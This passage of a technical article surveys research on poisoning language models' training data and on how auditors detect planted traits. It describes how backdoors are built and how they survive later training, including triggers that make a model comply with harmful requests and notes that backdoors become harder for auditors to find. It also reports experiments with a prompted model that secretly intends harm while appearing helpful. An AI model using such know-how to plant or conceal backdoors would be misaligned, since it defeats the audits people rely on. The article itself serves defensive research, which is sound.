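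| x in the poisoned example | Its gradient at w = −1 |
|---|---|
| −0.5 | +0.189 |
| −1.28 | +0.278 |
| −3 | +0.142 |

An example close to zero has little effect on the score, and so does one far from zero, because the target model already gets it right with confidence. No example can contribute more than 0.278, so the supplier needs at least 0.731 / 0.278, or about 2.6, poisoned examples for every clean one, however they are chosen.

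Other targets require far fewer poisoned examples. At w = 0.5 the clean gradient is −0.378, and a single poisoned example with x = −38 cancels a hundred clean ones, because the model gets it badly wrong and the gradient grows with the size of x. Text has no real equivalent of such an extreme example, since GPT-2 rescales its vector h to a standard size before the output layer uses it.

For neural networks, meeting the threshold in Lu and colleagues' formula is necessary to reach the target but does not guarantee it. The threshold falls as the number of possible answers rises. With GPT-2's 50,257 tokens, the formula gives a threshold about 28 times lower than with two answers, although Lu and colleagues found that the two-answer version predicted their results better.

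They tested this on image classifiers, using target weights made by directly editing a network to lower its accuracy. The thresholds for reaching the exact target weights ranged from 0.98 to 2.48 poisoned images per clean image. With enough poisoned data to meet the threshold, a network trained on the CIFAR-10 photographs lost 20 percentage points of accuracy, close to the 21.7 points lost through direct editing. It still lost 13.7 points with only 3 poisoned images per hundred clean ones.

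The QR code was an easier target because it fixed the direction of only 441 weights. GPT-2 also trained only on the generator's texts, so there was no clean data to cancel, and training stopped after 96 steps, long before the gradient could reach zero. The thresholds therefore don't apply directly to the QR code experiment.

### How many documents it takes

For some imprints, the share of poisoned data hardly matters. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) trained 72 models from scratch, with 600 million to 13 billion weights, and hid 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents in the data. Each document contained a short stretch of ordinary text, a trigger phrase and several hundred random tokens, to teach the model to write gibberish after the trigger. This is a simple backdoor, a response that appears only after its trigger.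 The backdoor failed with 100 documents but worked with 250 in models of every size, even though the largest had trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. The 250 documents made up 0.00016% of the tokens in the largest model's training data.

Souly and colleagues found the same pattern for a trigger that made a model switch from English to German. They found it again when they fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B to comply with harmful requests after a trigger. Raising the number of clean examples from 1,000 to 100,000 made little difference. Packing many poisoned examples into the same batch made each one less effective. They suspect that a model needs a certain number of successive training steps on poisoned data, however much each step contains.

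There is good reason to doubt that 250 documents could imprint a picture in a model's weights. Ordinary text almost never contains a backdoor's trigger, so training on clean text does little to undo the backdoor, even when there is much more of it. But the QR code's weights belong to punctuation marks and digits, and every batch of ordinary text changes them. The 13-billion-weight model saw about 620,000 clean tokens for each poisoned one. If clean text steadily pushed a weight the wrong way, the poisoned text would have to push about 620,000 times as hard per token to reverse it. A backdoor can also use whichever weights are convenient, while the picture needs specific ones. Souly and colleagues leave open whether more complex behaviour needs more data.

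The documents Souly and colleagues used were not covert either, as each contained both the trigger and the response. Results from Bouaziz and colleagues suggest that teaching a model a secret response without including it in the data need not take much more text. Their method worked with as little as 0.001% of 5 or 10 billion tokens, which is 50,000 to 100,000 tokens, while the 250 documents of Souly and colleagues contained 420,000. The comparison is loose, because Bouaziz and colleagues only required the response to rank among the model's 20 most likely choices. In their tests, printing the secret openly in the data still worked best.

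### Mixing and reordering

Thrush and colleagues did not test whether a picture survives dilution with clean text, but the gradient shows what it would take. If λ is the supplier's share of the data, the average gradient for a weight is

(1 − λ) × g_clean + λ × g_supplier

The sum from the reachability condition applies here too, but only its sign has to be right. If the supplier's text makes up a share λ of the mixture, it has to push more than (1 − λ)/λ times as hard as clean text wherever clean text pushes the wrong way. That is 9 times as hard at a share of 10%, and 99 times at 1%. Clean text would push some of the weights the right way by chance, so dilution would probably spoil the picture square by square, starting where clean text pushes hardest the wrong way. The Spanish data of Thrush and colleagues kept their effect when ordinary web text made up 10% of the mixture, but for a supplier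 to a pretraining corpus the proportions would be nearly reversed.

The order of the training texts is probably less of a problem. The weights barely move at the QR run's learning rate, so a text's gradient is nearly the same early or late in training. Reshuffling would put different texts together in each batch, which could change Adam's steps for weights with gradients close to zero. But the QR code tolerated the generator's partly random choice of words, so these small changes may not matter much.

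There is direct evidence for behaviour, including the randomly scattered texts of Bouaziz and colleagues. Souly and colleagues took copies of a Pythia model from about a quarter of the way through pretraining, halfway through and almost at the end, and trained each on poisoned batches at the same learning rate. All three copies had learned the language switch after about four batches.

### Later training

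Further training on clean text slowly weakens a backdoor. After five poisoned batches near the end of pretraining, the success rate of the language switch fell roughly with the logarithm of the number of clean steps, so each further drop took much longer than the last. In other runs, with at least 1,700 clean steps, the backdoors all started with success rates of nearly 100% but faded at different speeds depending on how Souly and colleagues had mixed in the poisoned text. They had too few runs to explain the differences.

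Clean training also made the backdoor more precise. Right after poisoning, phrases similar to the trigger sometimes activated it, but they soon stopped doing so. An auditor who tries random phrases is then less likely to activate the backdoor.

Results are mixed on whether backdoors survive the later training that turns a pretrained model into an assistant. The backdoors that Souly and colleagues planted during pretraining did not. Souly and colleagues write that in Zhang and colleagues (2024), gibberish backdoors survived but backdoors for harmful requests mostly didn't. They also write that Hubinger and colleagues (2024) found that backdoors added by fine-tuning lasted, especially in larger models.

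We can only roughly estimate how long the QR code would last. If training on later text pushes each weight up and down at random, a typical weight will drift by about √n times the learning rate after n steps of Adam. The QR code's weights had moved by at most 96 times the learning rate, so at the same rate the drift would match that movement after about 9,200 steps. At 0.00005, the rate that Souly and colleagues used to fine-tune Llama, it would take only about 92. By then roughly one sign in six would be wrong, even if every weight had originally moved as far as it could. That is too many errors for the code to be read, because a QR code corrects errors in groups of eight squares, and one wrong square spoils its whole group. If later text pushed the weights steadily in one direction, the QR code would become unreadable sooner. Later fine-tuning with LoRA add-ons on the internal layers would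 not change the output layer, so the QR code would survive.

### Rounding

Companies often store and run models in bfloat16, a 16-bit format with two or three significant digits. Between 0.125 and 0.25, neighbouring bfloat16 numbers are 2⁻¹⁰, or about 0.00098, apart. A weight in the QR code could have moved by at most about 0.0005, which is about half that gap.

If training lowers a weight from 0.1312 to 0.1309, both numbers round to 0.13086 and the change disappears. If the weight instead falls from 0.1314 to 0.1312, it crosses a rounding boundary. The first number rounds to 0.13184 and the second to 0.13086, so the sign of the change survives. The chance of crossing a boundary is the size of the change divided by the spacing between rounded values. Even if every weight in this range had moved the full distance, about half of the signs would be lost. Of the weights that moved a quarter as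 far, only one in eight would keep the sign of its change. Rounded values lie closer together for smaller weights, so below 0.125 a change of the full size would nearly always survive.

This assumes that the starting weights are rounded too. A reader who still has the exact starting weights would recover the sign correctly more often, with a probability of one half plus the size of the change divided by the spacing. That is about 99% for a weight that moved the full distance and 62% for one that moved a quarter as far.

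Rounding during training would be more destructive. Adding 0.000005 to a bfloat16 weight of 0.13 gives 0.13 again, so updates of that size would never change the weight. Trainers usually avoid this by keeping a more precise copy of the weights for the updates. But models can still learn in low precision. Morris and colleagues measured 3.5 memorised bits per weight in models they trained in bfloat16.

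Quantisation rounds a model's weights more coarsely, often to 8 or 4 bits each, to save memory when the model is in use. Masud and Shefa (2026), in *Audit at the Precision You Deploy*, tested how it affects a preference acquired through subliminal learning. They trained two Qwen students on number lists from a teacher that favoured pandas, two controls on lists from a neutral teacher, and two more students on text that openly praised or mentioned pandas. They then quantised the models with two common methods, HQQ and NF4, and measured how likely each model was to name the panda as its favourite animal.

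| Precision | Controls (average) | Students of number lists | Students of open panda text |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 bits | 17% | 53% and 56% | 51% and 51% |
| 8 bits, HQQ | 17% | 57% and 57% | 52% and 52% |
| 4 bits, HQQ | 17% | 61% and 67% | 50% and 52% |
| 4 bits, NF4 | 18% | 28% and 30% | 53% and 51% |

At 4 bits, one method strengthened the hidden preference and the other removed most of it, although the total size of their rounding errors differed by only about 4%. The effect depended on which weights the errors fell on. When Masud and Shefa shuffled HQQ's errors within groups of 64 weights, the gap between students and controls ranged from 0.2 to 1.6 times its original size.

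Yet both methods preserved more than 99% of the change that training had made to the weights, measured along its original direction. Rounding errors largely cancel out over billions of weights, so a change spread across them can survive as a whole even where single weights lose their part of it. This does not protect a picture, which has to be read one weight at a time. In this experiment, how much of the change survived did not predict how strongly the model would show the preference.

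Masud and Shefa suggest that preferences acquired from number lists are unusually sensitive to quantisation. Their comparison can't establish this, because the students trained on text openly about pandas had changed less in their weights and reached the same preference strength after 9 training steps, compared with 342 for those trained on number lists. The study covers only one model and one animal, but it shows that a test at 16 bits can overstate or understate a hidden preference in the 4-bit version that people use, so an auditor needs to test that version.

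## What can be found by reading the text

Before training, an auditor can examine only the text, because the model's weights and behaviour have not yet changed. Reading the text takes little effort compared with training a model, and it can expose imprints that depend on strange-looking text. Imprints are harder to find when every text is ordinary and only the collection as a whole is unusual.

### Triggers, repeats and gibberish

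A keyword filter removes every text that contains a word or pattern on a list. It is fast enough for a whole pretraining corpus, but it misses any trigger that nobody thought to list. Auditors can find some of these triggers by counting words and longer strings and checking which are far more common than in a reference corpus of comparable text from a source they trust. Such a count would expose the 32-character identifier that Thrush and colleagues trained a generator to print, because unrelated articles don't share strings of that length.

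A perplexity filter uses a language model to predict each text and removes the texts that the model predicts badly. It should catch the backdoor documents of Souly and colleagues, but a short stretch of gibberish in a long document is harder to catch. Suppose a document has 1,000 tokens with an average loss of 3, and a supplier replaces ten tokens in a row with random ones that have a loss of 10. The average loss rises only to 3.07 and the perplexity from 20 to 21.5, which looks normal. Scoring the document in short windows exposes the gibberish, since the ten random tokens alone have a perplexity of about 22,000. The filter also needs a lower limit on perplexity, because a text that repeats "en el año" until it reaches its maximum length is very easy to predict.

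Even a good filter produces mostly false alarms if altered texts are rare. If 250 documents out of 100 million contain a trigger, and a filter flags all of them along with 1% of the clean ones, it flags about a million documents, about one in 4,000 of which contains a trigger. A trainer who only wants to discard suspicious text may accept losing that many clean documents, but an auditor learns very little from the flags about whether somebody tampered with the data.

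The table gives estimates of which texts from the earlier experiments each check would catch. Most entries are judgements based on descriptions and printed samples, not test results.

| Training text | Counting repeated strings | Perplexity filter | Reading a sample |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trigger phrase followed by random tokens | Only if the phrase is rare elsewhere | Yes | Yes, if the sample includes one |
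| Texts crafted to match the gradient of a secret | Yes, because the data repeats them | Yes | Yes, if the sample includes one |
| Articles that print an identifier | Yes | Probably, in short windows | Yes |
| Unreadable text that lowers the norm | Probably not | Yes | Yes |
| Prose that draws the QR code or the 67 | Probably not | Probably not | Some oddities, but no sign of a picture |
| Number lists from a teacher with a preference | No | No | No |

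### Model judges and human readers

A model judge is a chat model that rates texts for signs of bias, harm or tampering. Unlike a keyword filter, it can detect a hint or a theme. Draganov, Dur and colleagues (2026) tested word-frequency filters and model judges in *Phantom Transfer*. These caught every sample with an overt trigger word but flagged under 6% of samples altered to favour a public figure, religion or country. Neither filtering nor paraphrasing reliably removed the effect of the altered samples.

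*From Data to Behavior* (Wang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) reports that a keyword filter and a GPT-4o judge found no bias in data that made a Qwen model favour pandas, the UK or Ronald Reagan. People and models had already screened the data for anything connected with those subjects, so a second screening of the same kind had little left to find. The result is therefore weaker evidence against such checks than it would be with unscreened data, but it does show that data can pass them and still change a model.

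People may notice things that a judge's instructions don't cover, but they read slowly. At 250 words a minute, one person would need up to about 630 hours to read the 98,304 texts of the QR run.

Ye, Steinhardt and colleagues (2026), in *Mass Producing Training Data with Surprising Side Effects*, tested how well people do with much smaller datasets. Their collection has 6,575 datasets, most with 150 prompts and answers. Many read like ordinary chat training data, but each one makes a small model more likely to show one of eight chosen behaviours. For example, one dataset consists of everyday questions unrelated to distress, yet a model trained on it responds to criticism with repeated apologies.

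Twenty-one machine-learning researchers each read eight datasets from a selection of 64 and, for each one, chose the behaviour they thought it would cause from the list of eight. Four others failed an attention check, in which the data showed the behaviour openly. The researchers saw ten examples from each dataset, could open the rest, and typically spent 2.6 minutes on it. They were right in 63% of trials. Random guessing would have scored 50%, rather than the usual 12.5% for eight options, because every dataset caused at least one behaviour besides its target and Ye and colleagues counted any behaviour the dataset caused as correct.

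OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol was right in 86% of trials on the same datasets. This figure flatters the model, because it often fell back on one answer, that the trained model would resist being shut down. Of the 82 trials in which it didn't name the target, it gave this answer in 64. Since 43 of the 64 datasets cause that behaviour, 44 of those answers counted as correct. An auditor who always gave the same answer without reading anything would have beaten the researchers:

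| Who predicted | Correct if only the target counts | Correct if any behaviour caused by the data counts |
|---|---|---|
| Random guessing | 12.5% | 50% |
| The 21 researchers | 21% | 63% |
| Always answering "resists shutdown" | 12.5% | At least 67% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 57% | 86% |

The model is still much better than the researchers when only the target counts as correct. Both had an easier task than a real auditor would, because they had a list of possible behaviours and every dataset had a side effect, so they didn't have to decide whether a dataset was clean. Without a list, Claude Opus 4.8 made four guesses per dataset, and none matched the target for 19% of the datasets in the collection. With the list, three versions of GPT-5.6 all missed the target for 20% of the datasets. Some of their wrong answers were real side effects other than the target. In a sample of 540 datasets from a newer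 version of the collection, counting any behaviour caused by the data as correct reduced the share that all three models missed from 44% to 28%.

The researchers did better when the text looked odd, scoring 22 points above chance on the least natural third of the datasets and 7 points above it on the most natural third. The hardest datasets were also somewhat less dangerous. Of the datasets whose effects all three models failed to predict, 53% had the same effect on all five other models that Ye and colleagues trained, compared with 84% of those whose effects the models predicted. Many of the effects were weak, and some disappeared when the researchers repeated the training.

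### A shift from 50% to 51%

Suppose that every text has one place where either of two wordings would do, and that the first appears 50% of the time in normal texts and 51% of the time in a supplier's altered texts. Even for a judge who knows exactly what to look for, finding the first wording raises the odds that a text was altered by a factor of only 0.51 / 0.50, or 1.02. If half of the texts were altered, a judge who flagged every text with that wording would be right 50.5% of the time. A more capable judge could not do better from this clue, because each text has only one such place.

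A large collection does contain that information. In n ordinary texts, the share with the first wording varies by chance with a standard error of √(0.5 × 0.5 / n). The shift of 0.01, measured in standard errors, is therefore

z = 0.01 / √(0.25 / n) = 0.02 × √n

With 100 texts, the deviation is 0.2 standard errors, which is too small to detect. It grows to 2 with 10,000 texts and 6.3 with 100,000. Chance alone would produce a deviation of 6.3 or more, in either direction, about once in four billion tries.

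This calculation assumes that the normal rate is known to be 50%. If the auditor has to estimate it from a reference corpus of another 100,000 texts, the estimate has its own error, and the deviation falls to 4.5. The calculation also assumes that the texts are independent. If the four versions of each article in the QR run always used the same wording, 100,000 texts would provide only as much information as 25,000, and the deviation would be 3.2 even if the normal rate were known exactly.

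An auditor usually doesn't know which wording to count and so has to check many features. At the usual 5% significance level, checking how often each of GPT-2's 50,257 tokens appears would produce about 2,500 false alarms in clean data. The simplest remedy, the Bonferroni correction, divides the 5% by the number of tests. A deviation then has to reach 4.9 standard errors for 50,257 tests, or 6.7 for all 2.5 billion ordered pairs of tokens. The shift of 6.3 standard errors would pass the first threshold but not the second, and with the reference corpus of equal size it would pass neither.

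The correction is strict because it is designed to avoid even one false alarm. An auditor who can tolerate a few may use the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure instead. It sorts the features from least to most probable under chance and accepts the first k if the k-th has a probability below k × 0.05 / m, where m is the number of tests. If the tests are independent, at most about 5% of the accepted features are false alarms on average. The procedure helps when an imprint shifts many wordings at once. If a thousand pairs of tokens had each shifted by about 6.3 standard errors, the threshold would drop from 6.7 to about 5.7 standard errors, and most of the pairs would pass.

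### What counts as a clean reference

Enough data can make any difference statistically significant, including the harmless differences between two honest suppliers. *Most biomedical publications show signs of LLM-assisted writing* (Holzwarth, González-Márquez and Kobak, 2026) shows both how a good reference can help and how it can go wrong. The paper estimates how many biomedical papers were written with help from a language model. A model's writing can be hard to recognise in a single paper, but it changes how often certain words appear across many papers. The paper used abstracts published between 2018 and 2022 to project that 33% of abstracts in December 2025 would contain the word "these", but 50% did. With about 300 abstracts, a gap that large is 6.3 standard errors.

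The gap also gives a minimum for the share of papers involved. If a share β of papers had help from a model, the observed frequency q is a mixture:

q = (1 − β) × p_human + β × p_model

Here p_human and p_model are the word's frequencies in the two kinds of paper. The second can't exceed 1, so

β ≥ (q − p_human) / (1 − p_human)

For "these", this gives 0.17 / 0.67, or at least 25% of abstracts. Holzwarth and colleagues combined many such words and estimated 68% for abstracts and 89% for full papers. By the same formula, a supplier must have altered at least 2% of the texts to produce the shift from 50% to 51%.

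Their reference, a projection from 2022, becomes less reliable each year as a guide to how people write without help, because people may pick up words from language models or avoid words associated with them. Ordinary change in word use was slower before then. *Delving into LLM-assisted writing in biomedical publications through excess vocabulary* (2024) reports that no word exceeded its projected frequency by more than one percentage point between 2013 and 2019. The shift from 50% to 51% is at that limit, so ordinary change could have caused it if the reference is old. Subject matter causes larger relative changes, such as in 2017, when "zika" was 40 times as common as projected.

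For the QR run, a better reference than ordinary Wikipedia articles would be rephrasings of the run's source articles by the original Llama 3.2 1B Instruct, with the same prompt and settings. Llama's rephrasings differ from Wikipedia in many ways unrelated to the QR code, so comparing them with Wikipedia would mainly show that a model wrote them. An auditor could produce the reference rephrasings only if the supplier disclosed the model and the source articles. Without this comparison, nobody knows how much the wording shifted.

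The results also depend on what the auditor counts. *Interpretable Embeddings with Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) notes that embeddings, which represent each text as a vector, can measure how much two datasets differ but not how, while word counts are easy to interpret but may miss context. An auditor can instead count features inside a model. A sparse autoencoder is a network that separates a model's internal activity into many features, some of which correspond to recognisable ideas. In the version that *Simple LLM Baselines are Competitive for Model Diffing* (2026) describes, the auditor runs a large model on every text and counts how often each feature is active in each dataset. Another model then describes the features with the largest differences. A large difference may still have an uninteresting explanation. For example, one feature that separated human from AI writing responded mainly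 to full stops and other punctuation.

Counting can find some signals that mean nothing to a reader. In experiments by Tang and colleagues, the frequencies of numbers alone carried part of a teacher's preference, so a frequency table would have contained that part of the signal. Such a table could miss a signal that depends on the order of the numbers.

### Letting a model add up the evidence

A language model's probabilities depend on far more patterns than an auditor could list, so two recent methods use those probabilities to look for a hidden trait across many texts.

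Wang and colleagues tried to predict how a dataset would change a model without training on it. They ran each text through the original model, recorded the model's internal activity at the last token, and averaged the results over the dataset. They then added a multiple of this average to the model's activity while it answered questions about its favourite animal, leader or place. The table shows how often Qwen3-14B named each subject.

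| Subject of the hidden bias | Before training | Predicted | After training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pandas | 13% | 26% | 30% |
| The UK | 5% | 13% | 11% |
| Ronald Reagan | 9% | 22% | 98% |
| New York City | 76% | 83% | 3% |

The method predicted the direction of the change correctly in three cases, though it badly underestimated the change for Reagan. It predicted the wrong direction for New York City. Its predictions took 10 to 27% of the computing time of the training runs. The results depend heavily on the multiple. In one test on the Reagan data, the prediction was 18% at a multiple of 2 and 0% at a multiple of 3. Wang and colleagues tried multiples from 0 to 8 and reported the best result, which an auditor couldn't identify without knowing the outcome. They did not test biased data mixed with clean data.

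Amram (2026), in *Base Models Can Detect Hidden Intentions That Prompted Classifiers Miss*, used probabilities instead of internal activity. A base model has had pretraining but no chat training. In the main experiment, a system prompt gave the chat version of Olmo 3 7B a secret desire to harm the user, but told it to act helpfully because it would have no opportunity to do harm. The model answered 300 everyday moral dilemmas, such as what to do after receiving too much change. Amram removed every answer that contained telltale words or that a model judge could distinguish from an ordinary reply.

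The base model then read each remaining answer x after two different introductions. Introduction A described an assistant that secretly wanted to harm the user, and introduction B described one that simply replied to messages. The score for an answer is

Λ(x) = log P(x | A) − log P(x | B)

A positive score means that the answer is more probable after the first introduction. A single answer is weak evidence, so Amram added up the scores of 30. In 94% of comparisons, the base model gave a higher total to 30 answers from the assistant with the secret desire than to 30 from the same assistant without it. Guessing would give 50%. GPT-4.1, which was shown the two possible system prompts and asked which one had produced each answer, reached 48% when its scores were added up in the same way. The chat model that had written the answers reached 36%.

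The method also worked on lists of numbers. It distinguished an owl-loving model's lists from a train-loving model's with 62% accuracy when given one list and 96% when given 30. If the scores follow a bell curve and each list adds independent evidence, 62% for one list implies about 95% for 30, close to the 96% observed.

An auditor has to supply the hypotheses, though. When Amram gave the base model six possible system prompts, it picked the right one 56% of the time from 30 answers, compared with 17% by chance. A vague introduction that mentioned only a hidden intention worked as well as the specific one on the harmful assistant, but it also led the base model to flag the owl-loving assistant, which had no hidden intention. The base model seems mostly to have detected that there was some special system prompt. It also overstated the strength of the evidence. Amram could correct this only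 by sampling the audited model under each hypothesis, which an auditor with only a dataset may be unable to do.

The auditor may not need the model that wrote the text. Qwen's base model recognised the harmful assistant from Olmo's answers 82% of the time. But all the models had about 7 billion weights, and the intentions came from system prompts. Intentions built in by training may be harder to detect. The base model also couldn't tell a secret desire to harm from a secret desire for friendship in lists of numbers, though it could in prose.

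### Finding a trait that nobody has named

An auditor with no list of suspects can search for a system prompt that would explain the data. *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization* describes a method for this called SALVE. Suppose that a teacher had the hidden system prompt s*. If the same model reads its answers with some other prompt s, its average loss is

L(s) = H + D(s*, s)

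H is the unavoidable uncertainty in the teacher's answers. D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far the probabilities under s are from those under s*. D is never negative and is zero when the two prompts give the same probabilities, so no prompt fits the data better than the original. The proof assumes unlimited, unfiltered data, which real datasets don't provide.

There are far too many possible prompts to try them all. SALVE therefore replaces the words of a system prompt with vectors and adjusts these, but not the model's weights, until the model predicts the data as well as possible. It then prompts the model to repeat its system prompt and builds a readable answer sentence by sentence, keeping the versions that predict the data best. On number lists from Qwen teachers with a preference for cats, dogs, eagles or owls, 18 of 20 recovered prompts named the right animal.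 When GPT-5.4-mini instead proposed prompts based on examples from the data and the scores of its earlier attempts, none of its 20 final prompts named the animal.

SALVE also worked on preference data. The researchers selected 25,000 pairs from a real dataset of 740,000 to encourage either sycophancy or harmful behaviour, using the log-linear method of Aden-Ali and colleagues. They ran SALVE three times with each of five models. For almost every model, a separate auditor model could identify the trait from at least one recovered prompt. SALVE almost always recovered generic prompts from random selections of the same dataset.

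The recovered prompts can contain invented details, such as a warning about being judgemental about carbohydrates in one prompt for sycophancy. A single prompt may also show only a dataset's most obvious effect. A correct finding doesn't prove that training will change a model, since SALVE recovered traits even from number lists that had almost no effect on Llama students. The researchers tested only random controls and datasets they had built to contain a hidden effect, so they haven't yet shown that the method finds unplanned effects in ordinary data.

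If one teacher has written datasets for several tasks, an auditor can look for what the datasets have in common. Egan and colleagues fine-tuned the same Qwen model separately on each dataset, assuming that a hidden trait changes the weights in much the same way each time, while the skills needed for each task vary. This goes well beyond reading the text, but it doesn't require the auditor to guess the trait.

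Take three datasets that change the weights by 1.1, 0.8 and 1.1 along the direction of the trait, and by 2, 6 and 10 along the direction of a skill. On average, the skill's change is six times as large. But dividing each average by its variance gives 50 for the trait and about 0.56 for the skill, so the trait now dominates. With many directions, the calculation is

û = S⁻¹Δ̄ / ‖S⁻¹Δ̄‖

where Δ̄ is the average change and S is the matrix of variances and covariances between datasets. Egan and colleagues prove that û is close to the trait's direction if the trait is much more consistent than any skill and its strength does not rise or fall with theirs.

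They tested this with animal preferences on ten tasks, including number lists, lists of names, code and news summaries. For each task, they calculated the direction from the other nine. Removing that direction from the change made by training removed the preference with almost no loss of skill. Subtracting several times too much made the model mention the animal even in answers to unrelated questions, so an auditor can learn what the trait is about. The auditor can't tell whether the original preference was for or against the animal, because the model also mentioned it when asked for its least favourite.

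The calculation always returns some direction, even if the teacher has no hidden trait, so an auditor has to check whether exaggerating that direction changes anything besides skill. Egan and colleagues tested only one model, trained with rank-8 LoRA adapters, and the teacher had the same system prompt for every task. They did not test traits that appear only after a trigger, which may not affect every dataset consistently enough for the method to find them.

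## Measuring which way the text pushes the weights

Thrush and colleagues scored every text by its effect on a picture in GPT-2's weights, and an auditor can do something similar with text from an unknown source. The auditor picks a property of the model, calculates how each text would push that property, and checks whether one supplier's texts push it unusually strongly. This requires the target model's weights but, in its simplest form, no training.

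### Scoring text against a declared property

1. Express the property as a differentiable number Φ, such as the log-probability of a harmful answer or the match between a patch of weights and a picture.
2. Calculate ∇Φ, the gradient of the property, at the model's current weights.
3. For each text i, calculate the gradient gᵢ of its ordinary training loss and the score sᵢ = −∇Φ · gᵢ. A positive score means that training on the text should raise Φ.
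4. Score a reference corpus on similar subjects in the same way.
5. Divide the difference between the supplier's average score and the reference average by its standard error.

As with word counts, the evidence is in the collection as a whole rather than in single texts. Suppose the scores have a standard deviation of 5 and average 0.2 across 10,000 reference texts and 0.6 across 10,000 texts from a supplier. If the scores follow a bell curve, a random supplier text outscores a random reference text only 52% of the time, but the supplier's average is 5.7 standard errors above the reference average.

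### Doing this for a million texts

Calculating a text's gradient takes roughly three times as much computation as running the text through the model. Storage can be a bigger problem. A full gradient for GPT-2 takes half a gigabyte, so the gradients of the QR run's 98,304 texts would take about 49 terabytes. An auditor with one declared property can avoid storing them by discarding each gradient after scoring it. If the property concerns only the QR code's 441 weights, the auditor can store just those 441 gradient values for every text in about 170 megabytes.

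An auditor who wants to test other properties later needs a compressed version of each gradient. The usual method is random projection, which multiplies the gradient by a fixed matrix of random numbers to produce a much shorter list. On average, the dot product of two short lists equals the dot product of the full gradients. Reddy, Abbas and colleagues (2026), in *Follow the Gradient*, reduced each layer's gradient to a 32 by 32 table, then approximated the table with 64 numbers. They calculated gradients for only the last four blocks of a small Qwen model. These shortcuts let them process 939,343 instruction examples in about an hour on eight H100 chips.

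These shortcuts suit broad properties better than small patches of weights. The last four blocks don't include the output layer, so an auditor looking for a QR code in that layer would have to add its gradients. Projecting each gradient to 1,024 numbers also causes a typical error of about 0.03 in the cosine between two gradients. These errors don't simply average out over a large dataset, because every text goes through the same random matrix.

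The full influence formula also includes the inverse of the Hessian, the table of second derivatives. K-FAC approximates each layer's part of the Hessian using two much smaller tables, one for the layer's inputs and one for the gradients at its outputs. For a layer with 768 by 768 weights, this replaces 348 billion numbers with 1.2 million. EK-FAC refines this by re-estimating how sharply the loss curves in each direction those tables define. According to *explaining undesirable model behavior*, a LessWrong post, researchers used such approximations in 2023 to calculate influence in models with up to 52 billion weights.

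An auditor may not need the Hessian. In *Bayesian Influence Functions for Hessian-Free Data Attribution*, Kreer, Wu and colleagues (2026) point out that the Hessian of a deep network often has no inverse, and they estimate influence by sampling nearby weights. In *Concept Influence*, Kowal, Paulo and colleagues (2026) report that simple approximations matched or beat standard influence functions and ran more than 20 times as fast. Reddy and colleagues dropped the Hessian because they only needed to rank examples.

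### When the dot product gives the wrong answer

The plain dot product assumes SGD, which worked poorly for Thrush and colleagues. Suppose a supplier's texts push 440 of the QR code's 441 weights in the right direction, each with an average gradient of 0.0001, and the last weight in the wrong direction with a gradient of 0.1. The dot product is 440 × 0.0001 − 0.1 = −0.056, so the texts appear to work against the QR code. But Adam would move all 441 weights by about the same amount and produce the QR code with one wrong square.

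An auditor can reduce this problem by dividing each gradient entry by the scale Adam would use, or by counting how many weights move in the suspicious direction. If the auditor doesn't know the trainer's optimizer, it makes sense to calculate the scores for both SGD and Adam.

Training also changes the model, so later gradients may point in a different direction. Reddy and colleagues found an example in models that had trained on insecure code and then gave harmful answers on unrelated subjects. They compared 6,000 examples of insecure code with 6,000 closely matched examples of secure code, and scored each one by how well its gradient matched the gradients of those harmful answers. The table shows how often a random insecure example outscored a random secure one, where guessing would give 50%.

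| Model used to calculate the gradients | Before training on insecure code | After training on insecure code |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Coder-32B | 55% | 60% |
| Mistral Small 24B | 43% | 87% |

The 43% is worse than no result, because an auditor who used the original Mistral model to compare two suppliers would have confidently accused the one with the secure code. If the scores follow bell curves, 43% corresponds to a difference of about 13 standard errors between the two sets of 6,000 examples, in the wrong direction.

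The result also depends on the target text. When Reddy and colleagues scored the code with the fine-tuned Qwen model but used harmful answers written by the Mistral model, the figure fell from 60% to 25%. A metagradient avoids the problem of later steps by following the whole training run, but the auditor must then simulate that run with the trainer's settings.

### Safety damage from harmless-looking examples

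The original weights can still be good enough for some purposes. Reddy and colleagues also studied Tulu 3, a popular collection of instruction data that can make models easier to trick into answering harmful requests. They scored its examples against 43,469 unsafe responses, using a Qwen model that they had not trained on the collection. They removed the highest-scoring 20% of examples and trained three other models on the rest. The table shows how often an automated attack got each model to comply with harmful requests.

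| Model | Trained on all the data | 20% removed by a model judge | 20% removed by gradient score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3 1.7B | 48% | 47% | 37% |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 38% | 39% | 30% |
| Olmo 2 1B | 48% | 46% | 41% |

The gradients evidently revealed something that the judge missed when reading the text. The models also did about as well on most tests of general ability as those trained on all the data. But a higher score did not always mean a more harmful example. Removing 40% of the data instead of 20% brought the attack's success rate on Llama back up to 39%.

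It is also hard to tell why particular examples scored highly. In one mathematics collection, the filter removed examples with Python error messages 1.7 times as often as average. It also removed about 40% of two collections of safety training data, including some refusals of harmful requests. The scores may therefore partly reflect a text's subject. Reddy and colleagues stress that they have not shown that any of these features causes the damage.

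This is probably the best evidence that gradient scores can find harmful groups of ordinary-looking examples. But the target was broad and known in advance, and nobody had designed the examples to hide an effect.

### Hidden traits in activations and gradients

An auditor can avoid computing gradients by examining activations, the model's internal activity as it processes a text. In *Persona Vectors*, Chen, Arditi and colleagues (2025) turned descriptions of traits such as sycophancy into directions in a model's activations. They measured how much further a dataset's responses lay along such a direction than the model's own responses to the same prompts. This difference predicted how training on the dataset would change the trait in the model.

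In *Concept Influence*, Kowal and colleagues use directions of this kind as targets for influence calculations. They tested the method on four datasets, including bad medical advice and faulty mathematics, that make Qwen2.5-7B behave badly in general. They report that it was the best of the four methods they compared for choosing which examples to remove.

Number lists from a teacher with a hidden trait are a harder case. Hadley and Gultepe took 512 lists from a teacher with an added steering vector for an animal and 512 from the same model without it. They ran both sets through the original model and compared the average activations. The difference was unrelated to the steering vector, and adding that difference to the model did not make it prefer the animal.

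They then calculated the average gradient of the loss with respect to the activations, which shows how the activations would have to change for the model to predict the lists better. These gradients correlated with the steering vectors for the right animals, clearly in Gemma 2B and less clearly in Llama 3.1 8B. In Gemma, adding the gradient to the model's activations moderately affected which animal it named as its favourite. But the signal was too weak for the animal's name to appear among the tokens the gradient promoted most.

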